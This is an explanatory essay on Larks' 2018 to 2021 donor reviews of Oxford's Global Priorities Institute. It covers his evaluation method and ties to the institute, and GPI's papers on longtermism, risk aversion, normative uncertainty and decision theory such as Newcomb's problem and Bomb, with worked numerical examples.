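# Larks' Reviews of the Global Priorities Institute for AI Safety Donors, 2018 to 2021

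## How Larks reviewed AI safety organisations, and why GPI was included

Between 2016 and 2021, a writer using the pseudonym Larks published a yearly review of research on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe. The reviews appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Larks wrote them for donors, and compared his role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies for investors. He had a background in institutional investment and was starting at a new hedge fund in 2018. By 2021, he wanted someone who had ignored the field all year to be able to read the review and choose a charity about as well as anyone can without interviewing the researchers.

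Larks reviewed the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research institute at Oxford University that was new in 2018, every year from 2018 to 2021. In those four reviews he commented on eighteen pieces of work, nearly all of them in ethics, decision theory or economics. Only one has AI in its title. GPI is therefore an unusual choice for a list of AI safety organisations, and how far a donor should trust Larks on it depends on what his method could detect and why he thought philosophy belonged on the list.

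### Output against budget

For each organisation Larks read the year's research, counting from one December to the following November, and set it against the budget. This gives a rough sense of what the organisation achieves per pound. He then compared the money in hand with the coming year's spending, as a sign of how urgently the organisation needed more. In 2018 he used the formula

reserves in years = (cash and grants) ÷ (next year's budget − funding already committed for each year)

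and from 2019 he dropped the subtraction. On the later version, a group with $3 million in hand and a $2 million budget has a year and a half of reserves, which is about the point where Larks stopped giving full credence to a charity's plea for more. He called the figures suggestive only. They also assume that an organisation holds its own cash and can run it down, which GPI, as part of a university, told him was not a meaningful way to describe its position.

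A more general problem with the first half of the test is that a donor cannot tell from an average what the next pound buys. Suppose an institute spends £1 million and publishes ten good papers, at an average of £100,000 each. Another £100,000 produces an eleventh only if a lack of money was preventing it. The gift might instead sit in reserve, replace a grant that someone else would have made, or pay part of the salary of a researcher whose best work is four years off. Larks knew this, and in 2017 he described a further step, after the averaging, in which he would consider what might raise or lower an organisation's cost-effectiveness at the margin. His opening statements from 2018 onwards omit that step and go straight to reserves, though he still applied it in individual cases. He admired the safety team at Google's DeepMind but thought small donations could do nothing for it. In 2021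 he noted that Redwood Research, a new safety group in Berkeley, did not expect much more output from more money. He also warned that small, productive groups often become less productive as they grow.

Deciding which work to credit to GPI is hard. In 2018 Larks reported that GPI let employees spend half their time on outside projects. One of the two papers he credited to GPI that year was such a project, and he took its quality as a sign that the policy might not halve the institute's cost-effectiveness. His later reviews list joint work under the first author's organisation, so a 2021 paper with a GPI co-author appears under Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. Because there are only two to seven pieces a year to judge GPI by, counting one paper under a different organisation changes the picture quite a lot.

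### What Larks counted

Larks assessed organisations on their papers rather than their outreach because he found papers easier to measure and thought progress would come from persuading AI researchers through technical work, not popular or political work. The first reason suits an academic institute like GPI, but the second does not, because few AI researchers base their design decisions on work in population ethics. Judging GPI by its papers also misses much of what Larks saw as its purpose, which was to give good academics a respectable career while they worked on the most important issues. If GPI succeeded, the result would be more academics working on those issues, some of them years later and at other universities.

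He also valued track record over promise. He argued that new organisations should be funded by people who know them well, and that wider groups of donors should come in once there are results an outsider can check, much as start-ups become public companies. In 2019 he added a warning that funders who back clever individuals tend to favour good talkers and their own friends. His first entry on GPI, in 2018, is hard to reconcile with either principle, because he judged GPI as an insider would. The entry had two papers to discuss, and much of the rest was about promise. He found the staff extremely impressive, thought the abstracts of unfinished papers looked useful, and expected output to rise in 2019. Output did rise as he expected, to five pieces in 2019 and seven in 2020.

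Other preferences mattered less. Larks wanted research to be free to read, and he criticised organisations that failed to put their papers on their own websites. GPI was a mild offender in 2018, since he found its working papers through links on the forum and not on the institute's main site. He also slightly preferred groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area, which he considered expensive, dysfunctional and over-funded by local donors, and this helped GPI a little because it was based in Oxford.

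Larks' view of strategy research, meaning work on how the field should proceed rather than technical work on AI systems, is more relevant to philosophy. He said in 2018 that such pieces changed his mind less often than they used to, and he gave them lower value. From 2019 he added that, as a non-expert, he found "wordy" pieces much easier to understand and evaluate than technical ones, although he thought the technical ones much more valuable. GPI's ethics papers are mostly wordy, so his judgements of them should be among his more reliable ones, though his scheme ranks such work fairly low. His judgements of the institute's formal papers should be less reliable, since he said every year that he had not generally checked the proofs.

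Alex Flint, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend), wrote a long response to the 2020 review. He praised Larks for reading papers and judging their quality instead of counting them. He also thought that the whole comparison depended on knowing which research is valuable, and that nobody could judge this quickly. He cared about depth, meaning technical work that really advances our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. He wrote that even for work from 2012 or 2018, it is fearsomely hard to say what moved the field forward. If so, moral philosophy is at least as hard to judge, because no experiment or working system will ever settle the matter. Flint also broadly agreed with Larks about strategy research. He thought it was important but very hard to do in a way that enlightens anyone, though he made an exception for some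 early work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Flint disagreed with Larks about growth. Larks' model of success was a flywheel in which researchers draw people in by finding interesting problems, then draw in more by solving them, which brings credibility and prestige. Flint called this thesis "completely wrong". He argued that more people and more papers create noise, and that most people cannot do deep work in the middle of it. He later clarified that he was happy to help anyone who wanted to contribute, but worried about recruitment by prestige. The dispute is relevant to GPI because a post at Oxford carries prestige. Linda Linsefors, who had founded a training camp for new safety researchers, replied that the field will need respectability whatever its side effects, and that the pressure to keep publishing is the main thing that stops academics from working deeply. Her second point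 seems more troubling for a review that scores an academic institute by its papers.

Rohin Shah, who ran a newsletter on alignment research, recommended the 2020 review to anyone wanting to donate in the area. He valued its breadth, as it included many papers from organisations working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value) that his own more technical newsletter had never covered. His recommendation is therefore not a second opinion on the philosophy. Neither Shah nor Flint was a complete outsider. Flint had helped to review a draft of the 2017 edition, and Shah had worked at one of the centres under review. Larks also wrote that he could not praise Shah's newsletter highly enough.

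### GPI enters the list

In 2018 Larks described GPI as a relatively new academic institute, led by the philosopher Hilary Greaves and staffed mainly by philosophers, with plans to hire more economists. GPI hired them slowly. In 2020 he reported two new postdoctoral researchers in economics and two in philosophy, and in 2021 he changed his description of GPI's subject from philosophical issues to "issues in philosophy and economics".

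Larks' later entries give 2018 as the year GPI was founded. The 2017 review is consistent with that, since it has no section on GPI and leaves it out of a short list of related organisations. This is only weak evidence for the exact date, because an institute still setting up in 2017 would have had no papers to review.

Larks never set out a case for adding GPI. He said only that the 2018 review included several groups he had not covered before and that he had read more widely. His entry on GPI suggests that its focus attracted him. He wrote that its research was very tightly focused, by the standards of academic philosophy, on important issues that bear on real decisions, and that it was "not directly AI Safety work".

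### A change of wording

Larks dropped that caveat in 2019. He wrote instead that GPI worked on philosophical issues likely to matter a great deal for setting global priorities, and that much of this work was, in his opinion, relevant to AI alignment. He repeated the sentence in 2020, and again in 2021 with economics added. This is consistent with the caveat, because research can be relevant to alignment without being alignment research. But a donor who read only the caveat would get a different idea of GPI from one who read only the later sentence, and Larks does not explain the change in any of the entries.

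Larks does not make the argument in his comments on individual papers either. Three of the eighteen comments mention AI. In 2018 he suggested that a paper on moral uncertainty could matter if AI systems have to learn moral reasoning. In 2019 he dismissed one objection to a decision theory because it would not trouble someone working on advanced AI. The third comment is on the 2020 survey of economic growth under transformative AI. A few others connect a paper to human extinction. This makes the paper relevant for anyone who already thinks AI is the most likely cause of extinction, but the same connection could be made for research on pandemics or asteroids.

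Larks' remarks elsewhere in the reviews support a better case. He saw some value in work that argues for the importance of the field, as papers on how much the far future should count do. Decision theory was already a central subject at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose research he had long admired, and he labelled three of GPI's five pieces in 2019 as decision theory. In the same 2019 review, he twice welcomed a list by the forum writer Wei Dai of open philosophical problems in AI alignment, because he thought capable philosophers might be willing to work on them. So the new wording may simply reflect what GPI published that year. If so, it should have changed again by 2021, when he labelled three of the four papers as ethics and none as decision theory.

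Larks came closest to a rule in 2020, when he wrote that he tried to cover work primarily concerned with AI or with general strategy on existential risk. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude most of GPI's output, including two papers on choosing under uncertainty that he discussed that year. He conceded that he applied it imperfectly and subjectively, by asking himself "does this seem relevant to the task at hand". His judgement sometimes went against other organisations. In 2020 he did not read the work on non-AI subjects from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and in 2019 he had declined to donate there because he found its research insufficiently focused on AI.

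In 2021, Larks covered only the GPI papers he considered more relevant to existential risk from AI. He left out those on temporal discounting, the practice of giving later benefits less weight than earlier ones, although he said they were also relevant. He had discussed a GPI paper on that subject in 2019. Because the 2021 entry is a selection, its count of four papers does not show whether GPI had become less productive since 2020.

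### Larks' ties to GPI

In 2018 Larks named GPI among the organisations where he had personal friends, and he told readers who worried about bias to give extra weight to the groups where he had none. He reported no financial ties to any of them beyond being a donor. He did not repeat the list of friends in later years. In each of the four years he showed a draft to representatives of the organisations he had contacted, including GPI. This gave them a chance to correct mistakes, but also to press for kinder wording. Nothing in the reviews suggests that GPI pressed for changes of that kind. In 2018 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative asked him after publication to remove its whole section, and he reluctantly complied.

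In 2019 Larks thanked the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson for reviewing the text. In 2020 he wrote approvingly of a paper by Wilkinson, which he placed under research from outside the listed organisations, and in 2021 he reported that Wilkinson had joined GPI as a postdoctoral researcher. This is weak evidence of favouritism, since the thanks came two years before the job, but it does show that Larks's reviewers and GPI's staff came from a small circle.

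By 2021 Larks had stopped disclosing specific conflicts of interest. He wrote that he had acquired many, that another ethical constraint prevented him from revealing all of them, and that readers should assume he could be conflicted about any organisation in the review. This warning covers his last entry on GPI, but outsiders can't tell whether he had a conflict there. He seemed to expect the series to continue, since he advertised for a research assistant for the following year and held back the first paper from Anthropic, then a new AI company, for the next edition.

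## The ethics papers: how much the far future should count

Eight of the eighteen works Larks discussed are about ethics or its use in government. Nearly all of them bear on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now. GPI's fullest statement of that view is the 2021 version of *The case for strong longtermism*, by Hilary Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill. This section starts with that paper because most of the others test something it relies on.

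### The case for strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the claim that in our most important decisions, the best options are those that are best for the far future. In the 2021 wording, any option close to the best overall must also be close to the best for the far future and do much more good there than in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill defend this first as a claim about value and then as one about what we ought to do.

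The claim about value assumes that the future could hold a vast number of lives and that some things we can do now would predictably make it better. Greaves and MacAskill compare options by expected value, the average of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives, and they repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and with a very restrictive 10¹⁴. For AI, they suppose a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and that $1 billion of careful spending would lower that chance by a hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 then does as much good as saving a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the lower one and 100 on the restrictive one. Spending $100 on malaria nets saves about 0.025 of a life.

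Greaves and MacAskill argue that if improving the far future would do the most good, we ought to do it, because the usual moral constraints and personal freedoms count for little when the stakes are this high. Andreas Mogensen, a GPI philosopher who wrote five of the eighteen works alone, has rejected that inference, partly because many ways of improving the far future also change who will exist, so if we fail to act, we may not leave anyone worse off.

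Larks called the paper persuasive and diligent, and expected most of his readers to agree with it already. He also noticed that its claim was narrower than in earlier discussions, covering only the most important decisions, such as where to give and which career to choose. He was right. The Global Priorities Institute (2021) announced that the new version used a revised definition, and the older abstract, quoted in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism”*, had used the phrase "a wide class of decision situations". But Larks left out the claim about duty, which is the easier one to resist, and didn't say which premise a doubtful reader should examine.

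### Later people and additional people

In the sums above, a life in a thousand years counts as much as a life today. In *'The only ethical argument for positive δ'?* (2019), Mogensen considered whether we may give later people less weight because we are less closely related to them, much as parents may favour their own children. Larks summarised this correctly, then added a speculation, which he labelled extreme, that becoming more closely related to our ancestors might influence them to treat us better. He did not mention that the argument, if it works, counts against strong longtermism.

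The sums also assume that additional happy lives make the world better in proportion to their number. Many people reject this. Someone who cares about average welfare, for example, sees no gain in a larger population that is no better off. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, in *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds* (2020), showed that such people should often act as if they cared about a sum, because there are a huge number of lives that our choices don't affect, including those of all the animals that have ever lived.

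Take 1,000 background lives at welfare 0. Adding 10 lives at welfare 5 raises the average by 50/1,010, or about 0.050. Adding 20 raises it by 100/1,020, or about 0.098. Twice as many lives bring almost twice the improvement, as they would for someone who simply added up welfare. In general, if there are N background lives with average welfare a, adding n lives at welfare w changes the average by

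n(w − a) ÷ (N + n)

and while n is small compared with N, this is very nearly proportional to n(w − a). Each new life counts for the amount by which it exceeds the background average. Larks put this neatly when he wrote that it would be very worthwhile to add many lives better than that of the average historical rodent.

He also said that believers in average welfare should care about extinction quite a lot, "if not quite as much" as people who care about the total. This qualification is correct and could matter a good deal. With the same 1,000 background lives, adding 1,000 lives at welfare 5 raises the average by 2.5, and adding a million raises it by 4.995. No number of added lives at that level can raise it by 5. An astronomically large future therefore gets its full weight only if the background population is much larger still.

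Larks added that it was unclear what to do about aliens. Distant aliens whom we cannot affect would enlarge the background, which makes the average behave even more like a sum. They would also change the welfare level that new lives must exceed to raise the average. Suppose the 1,000 lives at welfare 0 share the universe with 10,000 aliens at welfare 10. The average is now about 9.1, and adding ten human lives at welfare 5 lowers it slightly. On those numbers, someone who wants to maximise average welfare would have a reason to oppose a larger human future. So although the average behaves like a sum, whether that sum favours our survival depends on the welfare of other creatures, which nobody knows.

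Larks said he had always considered such conclusions close to a refutation of the average view, but was glad to have a proof for people who hold it. Tarsney and Thomas also obtained similar results for several egalitarian theories, which he did not mention. They published the paper in the journal *Ergo* in 2024.

A different objection comes from the Asymmetry, the view that bringing a miserable person into existence makes the world worse, but bringing a happy one into existence does not make it better. This seems to imply that extinction would be good, since any long future will include some miserable lives and the happy ones cannot make up for them. In *Do not go gentle* (2021), Mogensen replied that on the most defensible version of the view, some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other, so a neutral thing and a bad thing together can be neutral overall. Larks found this counterintuitive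 and reasonably blamed the Asymmetry itself. Mogensen's reply blocks an argument for extinction, but it does not show that preventing extinction is urgent.

### Risk aversion

In *Long-termism for risk averse altruists*, Mogensen found that risk aversion may favour longtermism, even though buying malaria nets will probably help someone and a gift to reduce existential risk will almost certainly change nothing. The high expected value of reducing existential risk comes from a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Mogensen used a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which cautious people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify.

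The reason is easiest to see with a simpler form of caution. Suppose the world will be worth 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. A cautious person ranks prospects by the expected square root of their value, which gives a loss more weight when the value is already low. A donor can either add 2 to the value of the good outcome or raise its probability to 0.918.

| Option | Expected value | Expected square root of the world's value | Expected square root of the donor's own effect |
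|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90 | 9.00 | 0 |
| Add 2 to the good outcome | 91.8 | 9.09 | 1.27 |
| Raise its probability to 0.918 | 91.8 | 9.18 | 0.18 |

The two gifts have the same expected value, but the cautious person prefers the one that makes disaster less likely. Buchak's theory gives the same ranking. For instance, if the person squares the probability of the good outcome, doing nothing scores 81, adding 2 to the good outcome scores 82.6, and making disaster less likely scores 84.3. The last column shows that the ranking reverses if the donor is instead cautious about the good they personally do. Adding 2 to the good outcome has a 90% chance of achieving something, while the other gift has a 1.8% chance.

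Larks thought the paper excellent. He compared the argument to buying insurance, and said that people should be risk averse about outcomes, not about the direct impact of their actions. The argument now seemed totally obvious to him, but he had never heard anyone make it until two months earlier, and he took this as a sign of real progress. His summary gets the central idea right but states it too firmly. The Global Priorities Institute (2018) reported only that the answer depends on whether someone cares about their own impact or about the total value in the world. Larks also omitted Mogensen's finding that there is some reason to think ambiguity aversion counts against longtermism. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* describes ambiguity aversion as particular caution about actions whose possible outcomes have unknown probabilities. The probabilities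 of an AI catastrophe are among the least settled, so the omission matters to Larks' readers.

Larks gave no argument for preferring caution about outcomes. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen and colleagues, 2022) supplied one. Suppose that if you do nothing, a coin toss will leave the world worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. One action raises these values to 20 and 10. Another leaves heads at 10 and raises tails to 21. The second action is better for the world, because both actions give a 50% chance of 10, but the second gives a 50% chance of 21 where the first gives a 50% chance of 20. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference may still choose the first, because it adds 10 either way, while the second adds nothing on heads. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such a preference cannot come from pure benevolence, though they leave open whether other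 moral reasons could support it.

They also say that caution about the state of the world "can go either way" on preventing catastrophes. This significantly qualifies Larks' insurance analogy. In the table, the worst outcome is worth 0, so a cautious person always wants to make it less likely. But if humanity could survive into a future worse than extinction, preventing extinction also raises the chance of the worst outcome.

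Pettigrew (2022) built such a case in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* He gave extinction within a century a probability of 1 in 100, a billion years of great happiness 1 in 100,000, and a billion years of equally great misery 1 in 10 million. Almost all the remaining probability went to a middling future. The happy future is a hundred times likelier than the miserable one, so anyone who maximises expected value will want to prevent extinction. He then applied Buchak's theory with moderate risk aversion, such that someone would accept 35 units of a good for certain in place of a 50% chance of 100. The happy future's weight drops to about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable one's rises to about 15 in 100 million. Misery then counts almost five times as much as happiness, so a donation that hastens a painless extinction ranks above one that delays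 it.

Pettigrew checked how far this depends on his numbers. Changing the probability of extinction doesn't affect the ranking, but raising the value of the happy future does, and he estimates that the ranking flips at about two and a half times the original value. It can also flip if the money improves the odds of good futures over bad ones, given that humanity survives. At his original level of caution, a small improvement is enough to make preventing extinction the better choice, though more cautious people would need a larger one. Much AI safety work tries to improve these odds, since it aims for AI systems to serve human interests as well as leave humans alive, so the result is less alarming for donors to that work than the paper's title suggests.

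Pettigrew also argued that even people who enjoy risk should choose cautiously here, because their choice could seriously harm others. He compares them to the leader of a roped party of climbers, who should turn back if several members would not accept the danger. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objected that nobody has found a way to combine people's attitudes to risk that works both when the population is fixed and when our choices determine who will exist. This objection weakens the argument from respect for others, but does not help a donor who is personally cautious. That donor could still reject Buchak's theory because of its implications. Pettigrew stayed neutral on whether to give up the theory of value or accept the conclusion. Both papers were published in journals in 2024, Mogensen's in *Noûs* and Pettigrew's in *The Monist*.

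### What the view would ask of people and governments

If the far future matters as much as Greaves and MacAskill think, rich people's moral obligations change. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen (2021) argued that utilitarians seem committed to putting the long-term future ahead of people now living in extreme poverty. Larks, who covered the paper in 2020, described this as a duty to transfer resources to future generations. That is slightly misleading, because the best way to improve the future may be to prevent a catastrophe rather than to make later people richer.

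Tyler John and MacAskill applied the same concern to government in *Longtermist institutional reform* (2020), proposing impact assessments for future generations, citizens' assemblies and separate legislative chambers. Larks approved of the project but thought the proposals read like "policies that sound nice", and he blamed environmental impact assessments for making it very hard to build infrastructure. This is a fair worry about new assessments, since future people also lose when useful projects stall, but it doesn't apply to the other proposals. He said only that there were good reasons choosing citizens by lot had rarely been used.

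### Thorstad's limits, and the AI safety donor

David Thorstad, who had joined GPI as a postdoctoral researcher by the 2020 review, asked in *The scope of longtermism* (2021) how many decisions strong longtermism covers. He accepted that it holds for some, giving the example of a survey to find asteroids large enough to threaten humanity, but doubted that many others are similar. Larks reported that Thorstad thought strong longtermism failed for virtually any question, such as how to fund malaria programmes, except a few about existential risk. Thorstad himself concluded more tentatively that its scope may be narrower than people commonly suppose.

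One of his reasons is that large effects on the distant future may become improbable faster than they become valuable. A 1 in 100 chance of helping 1,000 people adds 10 to the expected number helped, a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping 10,000 adds 1, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of helping 100,000 adds 0.1. Enormous benefits would then add very little. His other reason is that unpredictable long-run effects cancel out in expectation. Saving a child from malaria may change who is born for centuries, but we have no evidence about whether those changes will be good or bad, which leaves only the value of the child's own life. GPI's researchers had been asking since 2018 whether anything apart from reducing existential risk escapes this problem, a question that also led to the institute's work on cluelessness.

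The two 2021 papers are compatible, though Larks did not say so. Greaves and MacAskill mainly discuss people who can give to any cause, while Thorstad discusses the many decisions with narrower options. A health official choosing between malaria programmes could accept both papers and ignore the far future. Thorstad accepts that the far future might matter most in a few areas, including AI safety, so his paper gives people who already donate to AI safety little reason to switch to malaria nets.

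It does give them a reason to look closely at which AI safety group they support. Even on the restrictive estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, Greaves and MacAskill's figures make AI safety 4,000 times as effective as malaria nets, so a donor could cut their guess about what the money achieves a thousandfold and still prefer AI safety. It is much harder to be confident that the money would help rather than harm. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, and finding one early is very unlikely to make a collision more likely. But a grant to an AI safety group might pay to train a researcher who goes on to make AI systems more powerful. If the chances of helping and harming were almost equal, the far-future benefits would cancel out here too.

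Greaves and MacAskill's paper appeared in 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection that Thorstad co-edited. In *Beyond existential risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue against treating existential risk reduction as the overwhelming priority. They reject the assumption that almost every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible, and think we can also influence which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent. A donor who agrees with them could remain a strong longtermist and still move money away from preventing extinction. But the donor would need evidence that today's efforts to shape values and institutions will have lasting effects in a known direction, and Thorstad argues that such evidence is rare.

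## The papers on decisions, probability and economic growth

The calculations in the ethics papers rank options by expected value, and Pettigrew showed in his argument about extinction how much the ranking can change under a more cautious rule. A person who can't choose between the two rules needs a way to combine them, and may also be unsure which way to use. In 2018 Larks praised a paper on this problem by Philip Trammell, an economist at GPI, who wrote it as an outside project.

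### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

Trammell's *Fixed-Point Solutions to the Regress Problem in Normative Uncertainty* concerns people who must act without knowing which theory of right action is correct. Suppose an act will be worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. You are 50% confident in ranking acts by expected value, which gives this act a score of 0.5. You are also 50% confident in a cautious theory that averages the expected value with the worst case, which gives it 0.25. You then need a theory about what to do when theories conflict, and you are split in the same way about that. Applying both theories to the scores of 0.5 and 0.25 yields 0.375 and 0.3125. Another round yields about 0.344 and 0.328. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each time, and both scores converge on one third.

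Trammell proved that this happens under certain conditions. There must be a finite number of theories, each of which scores every act, and a small change in a theory's inputs must make only a small change in its output. The same theory must be correct at every level. Finally, when the scores at one level differ, the right score must lie strictly between the highest and the lowest. The highest score then falls at each level and the lowest rises. They cannot approach two different numbers, because applying the theories again would narrow the gap, so they approach a single number. That number is a fixed point, since applying the theories to it leaves it unchanged. A second theorem drops some of these conditions but continues the regress past infinitely many levels.

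The scores must also be cardinal at every level, meaning that the distances between them matter as well as their order, because otherwise there would be no gap to shrink. Larks mentioned only this condition, as though it were enough. The requirement to compromise between the highest and lowest scores is at least as important, and Trammell showed what goes wrong without it. Suppose you give 99% of your credence at every level to expected value and 1% to judging acts by their worst possible outcome. One act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, while another is certain to be worth 0.0001. The worst-case theory scores the first act at 0 at every level, which lowers its expected-value score from 0.99 to 0.98, then to 0.97, and by the 917th level to below 0.0001, so the second act wins. If you also give some credence to judging acts by their best possible outcome, the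 scores never meet. Trammell called the first result deeply counterintuitive and admitted that he could not fully rule out such theories.

Larks thought the paper mattered to the extent that AI systems will have to learn moral reasoning, and may not be able to ignore the regress as people usually do. Trammell does not draw this link, and I doubt that his theorem would help a designer much, although it does show that the regress need not make moral reasoning pointless. To apply it to ethics, the designer would first have to put, say, a theory of rights and a theory of total welfare on one scale, which Trammell assumes is possible. The answer can also depend on whether an agent combines moral and factual uncertainty in a single step or deals with them in turn. In one of Trammell's examples, the two methods favour different acts. A designer could instead avoid the regress, much as people do,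 by fixing a rule at some level and stopping there.

In 2019 Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed treating moral theories as parties negotiating a deal, instead of averaging their scores. Larks was interested in possible trades across different dilemmas, and guessed that effective altruists might have to follow conventional morality even more strictly in return for maximising value in their charitable work.

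### Newcomb's problem and the Bomb

Expected value has rival definitions, which lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. *The evidentialist's wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2019) uses a medical version. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and you may take box B alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put ten doses in B if she predicted that you would take it alone, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

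Under causal decision theory, you should do whatever will cause the best results. The predictor has already acted, so you should take both boxes, which gets you one more dose whatever B contains. Under evidential decision theory, you should do whatever would be the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, that means taking B alone, because people who do so get 9.9 doses on average, and people who take both get 1.1.

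Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed functional decision theory. Its followers choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever it runs. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) compares this to predicting that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42. The prediction and the display both depend on addition. If the predictor simulates you, her prediction and your choice both depend on one procedure, so you should take B alone. Functional and evidential theories differ when a correlation doesn't come from a shared procedure. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. An evidential theorist avoids smoking because it would be evidence of having the gene, while causal and functional theorists smoke.

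MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argued against the theory with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. Causal and evidential decision theorists take Right and pay the $100. Followers of functional decision theory take Left, reasoning that if their decision procedure outputs "Left", the simulation did too, and so there would be no bomb. MacAskill objected that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

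Larks found most of the critique unconvincing and said that Bomb basically begged the question. Abram Demski of MIRI, whom Larks credited as a co-author for his detailed comments, gave a fuller answer, arguing that we should judge a policy by its prospects before the prediction. Someone whose policy is to take Left saves $100 almost every time and dies once in a trillion trillion times. That policy is better unless dying is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. On this view, a person looking at the bomb chose an excellent policy and was unlucky.

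Larks has a point, because anyone who insists on judging the act by what you know when you act has already rejected the functional theory. But he said that Bomb begged the question about Newcomb's problem in particular, and I think he was wrong about that. An evidential theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem and still takes Right in Bomb, so someone can share the intuition that motivates the functional theory and find its advice about the bomb absurd.

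One commenter asked what the simulated version of you sees, which the case leaves open. If it sees an empty Left box, you can infer from seeing a bomb that the predictor has made her rare mistake, and even a follower of the functional theory takes Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) settles the question by having the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing the bomb.

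Larks dealt less well with the other objections. He took MacAskill to be complaining that the functional theory is too complicated for humans to calculate, and replied that this would not matter to someone working on advanced AI. But MacAskill made the point about all three theories. MacAskill also said that the best procedure to code into an AI would be far messier than any of them, and would depend on how much computing power it had. Larks did not discuss the objection that seems most relevant to AI, which is that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. The two machines compute different things if the sign means "negative" there too, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive". Demski accepted that this sort of indeterminacy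 is a problem, but thought the other decision theories face it too.

Larks treated the academic criticism as mildly good news for MIRI because he thought it missed the mark, though he accepted that the critics had shown MIRI's researchers misunderstanding the academic work they attacked. One of those critics, Wolfgang Schwarz, had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares' paper for a philosophy journal. He reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended major revisions and that the editors rejected the paper. The dispute was still unresolved in 2026, when *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* repeated the complaint that people in the rationalist community, where the theory is popular, often make philosophical errors about decisions.

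### The evidentialist's wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue that altruists should usually act on evidential decision theory even if they think causal decision theory is much more likely. The universe is probably very big, and many people in it may resemble you and face similar choices. If you take one box in Newcomb's problem, you gain evidence that they will do the same and benefit too. An evidential theorist counts all these benefits, while a causal theorist counts only the ones you bring about.

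This can outweigh a strong belief in the causal theory. Suppose you give the evidential theory a credence of only 1%. If it is true, the evidential choice gains 1 for each of 1,000 correlated agents, so its expected gain is 1% of 1,000, or 10. If the causal theory is true, the causal choice gains 1, so its expected gain is 99% of 1, or 0.99. With these stakes, the evidential choice has the higher expected gain whenever there are more than 99 correlated agents. The argument needs altruism because a selfish person would not care how the others fared.

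The argument also needs the premise that we should hedge between decision theories, giving more weight to the one with more at stake. MacAskill and colleagues defend this with two cases. In the first, the visible box holds a stick of gum and the closed box may hold a million doses of the cure. Leaving the gum seems sensible, even to someone who leans towards the causal theory. In the second, the visible box holds a million doses, and the closed box holds another million plus the gum if the predictor expects you to take it alone. Now only the gum is at stake for an evidential theorist, and taking both boxes seems right. They compare the stakes by giving outcomes the same values under both theories, which disagree only about which probabilities to use.

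They concede that Trammell's regress is a major challenge. If you are unsure whether to hedge, you need a further theory about how to handle that doubt. One rival to hedging is to follow whichever theory you find most likely and ignore the others, an uncompromising view of the kind that causes trouble for Trammell's proof. They assume that the regress has some solution and leave open whether people ought to hedge at all.

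The correlated agents must also want roughly what you want. In one of the paper's examples, you have an evil twin who gives his winnings to an anti-charity that undoes your charity's work. He faces the same choice for half the money, which cuts the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800 while the causal stakes stay at $10,000. Enough evil twins would reverse the wager. A more general worry is that a one-in-a-million credence in evidential decision theory would still decide the choice if there were slightly more than a million suitable agents, and a large enough universe could outweigh almost any doubt about the theory.

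Larks summarised the main argument accurately but did not say whether he accepted it. He thought it pushed the evidential theory towards the functional one, though the two would still disagree about smoking. More exactly, the wager supports both theories against the causal one, since the authors point out that it works equally well for someone torn between causal and functional decision theory. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Decision-theoretic uncertainty*.

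### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Many people would resist the wager because it lets an unlikely possibility with huge stakes decide what they do. The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. However little you trust him, he can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) thinks that accepting such a gamble is not irrational but should be optional. Larks covered the paper in 2020, the year of a major revision.

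Tarsney replaces expected value with stochastic dominance. Option A dominates option B if, for every level of value, A has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it has a higher chance. In symbols:

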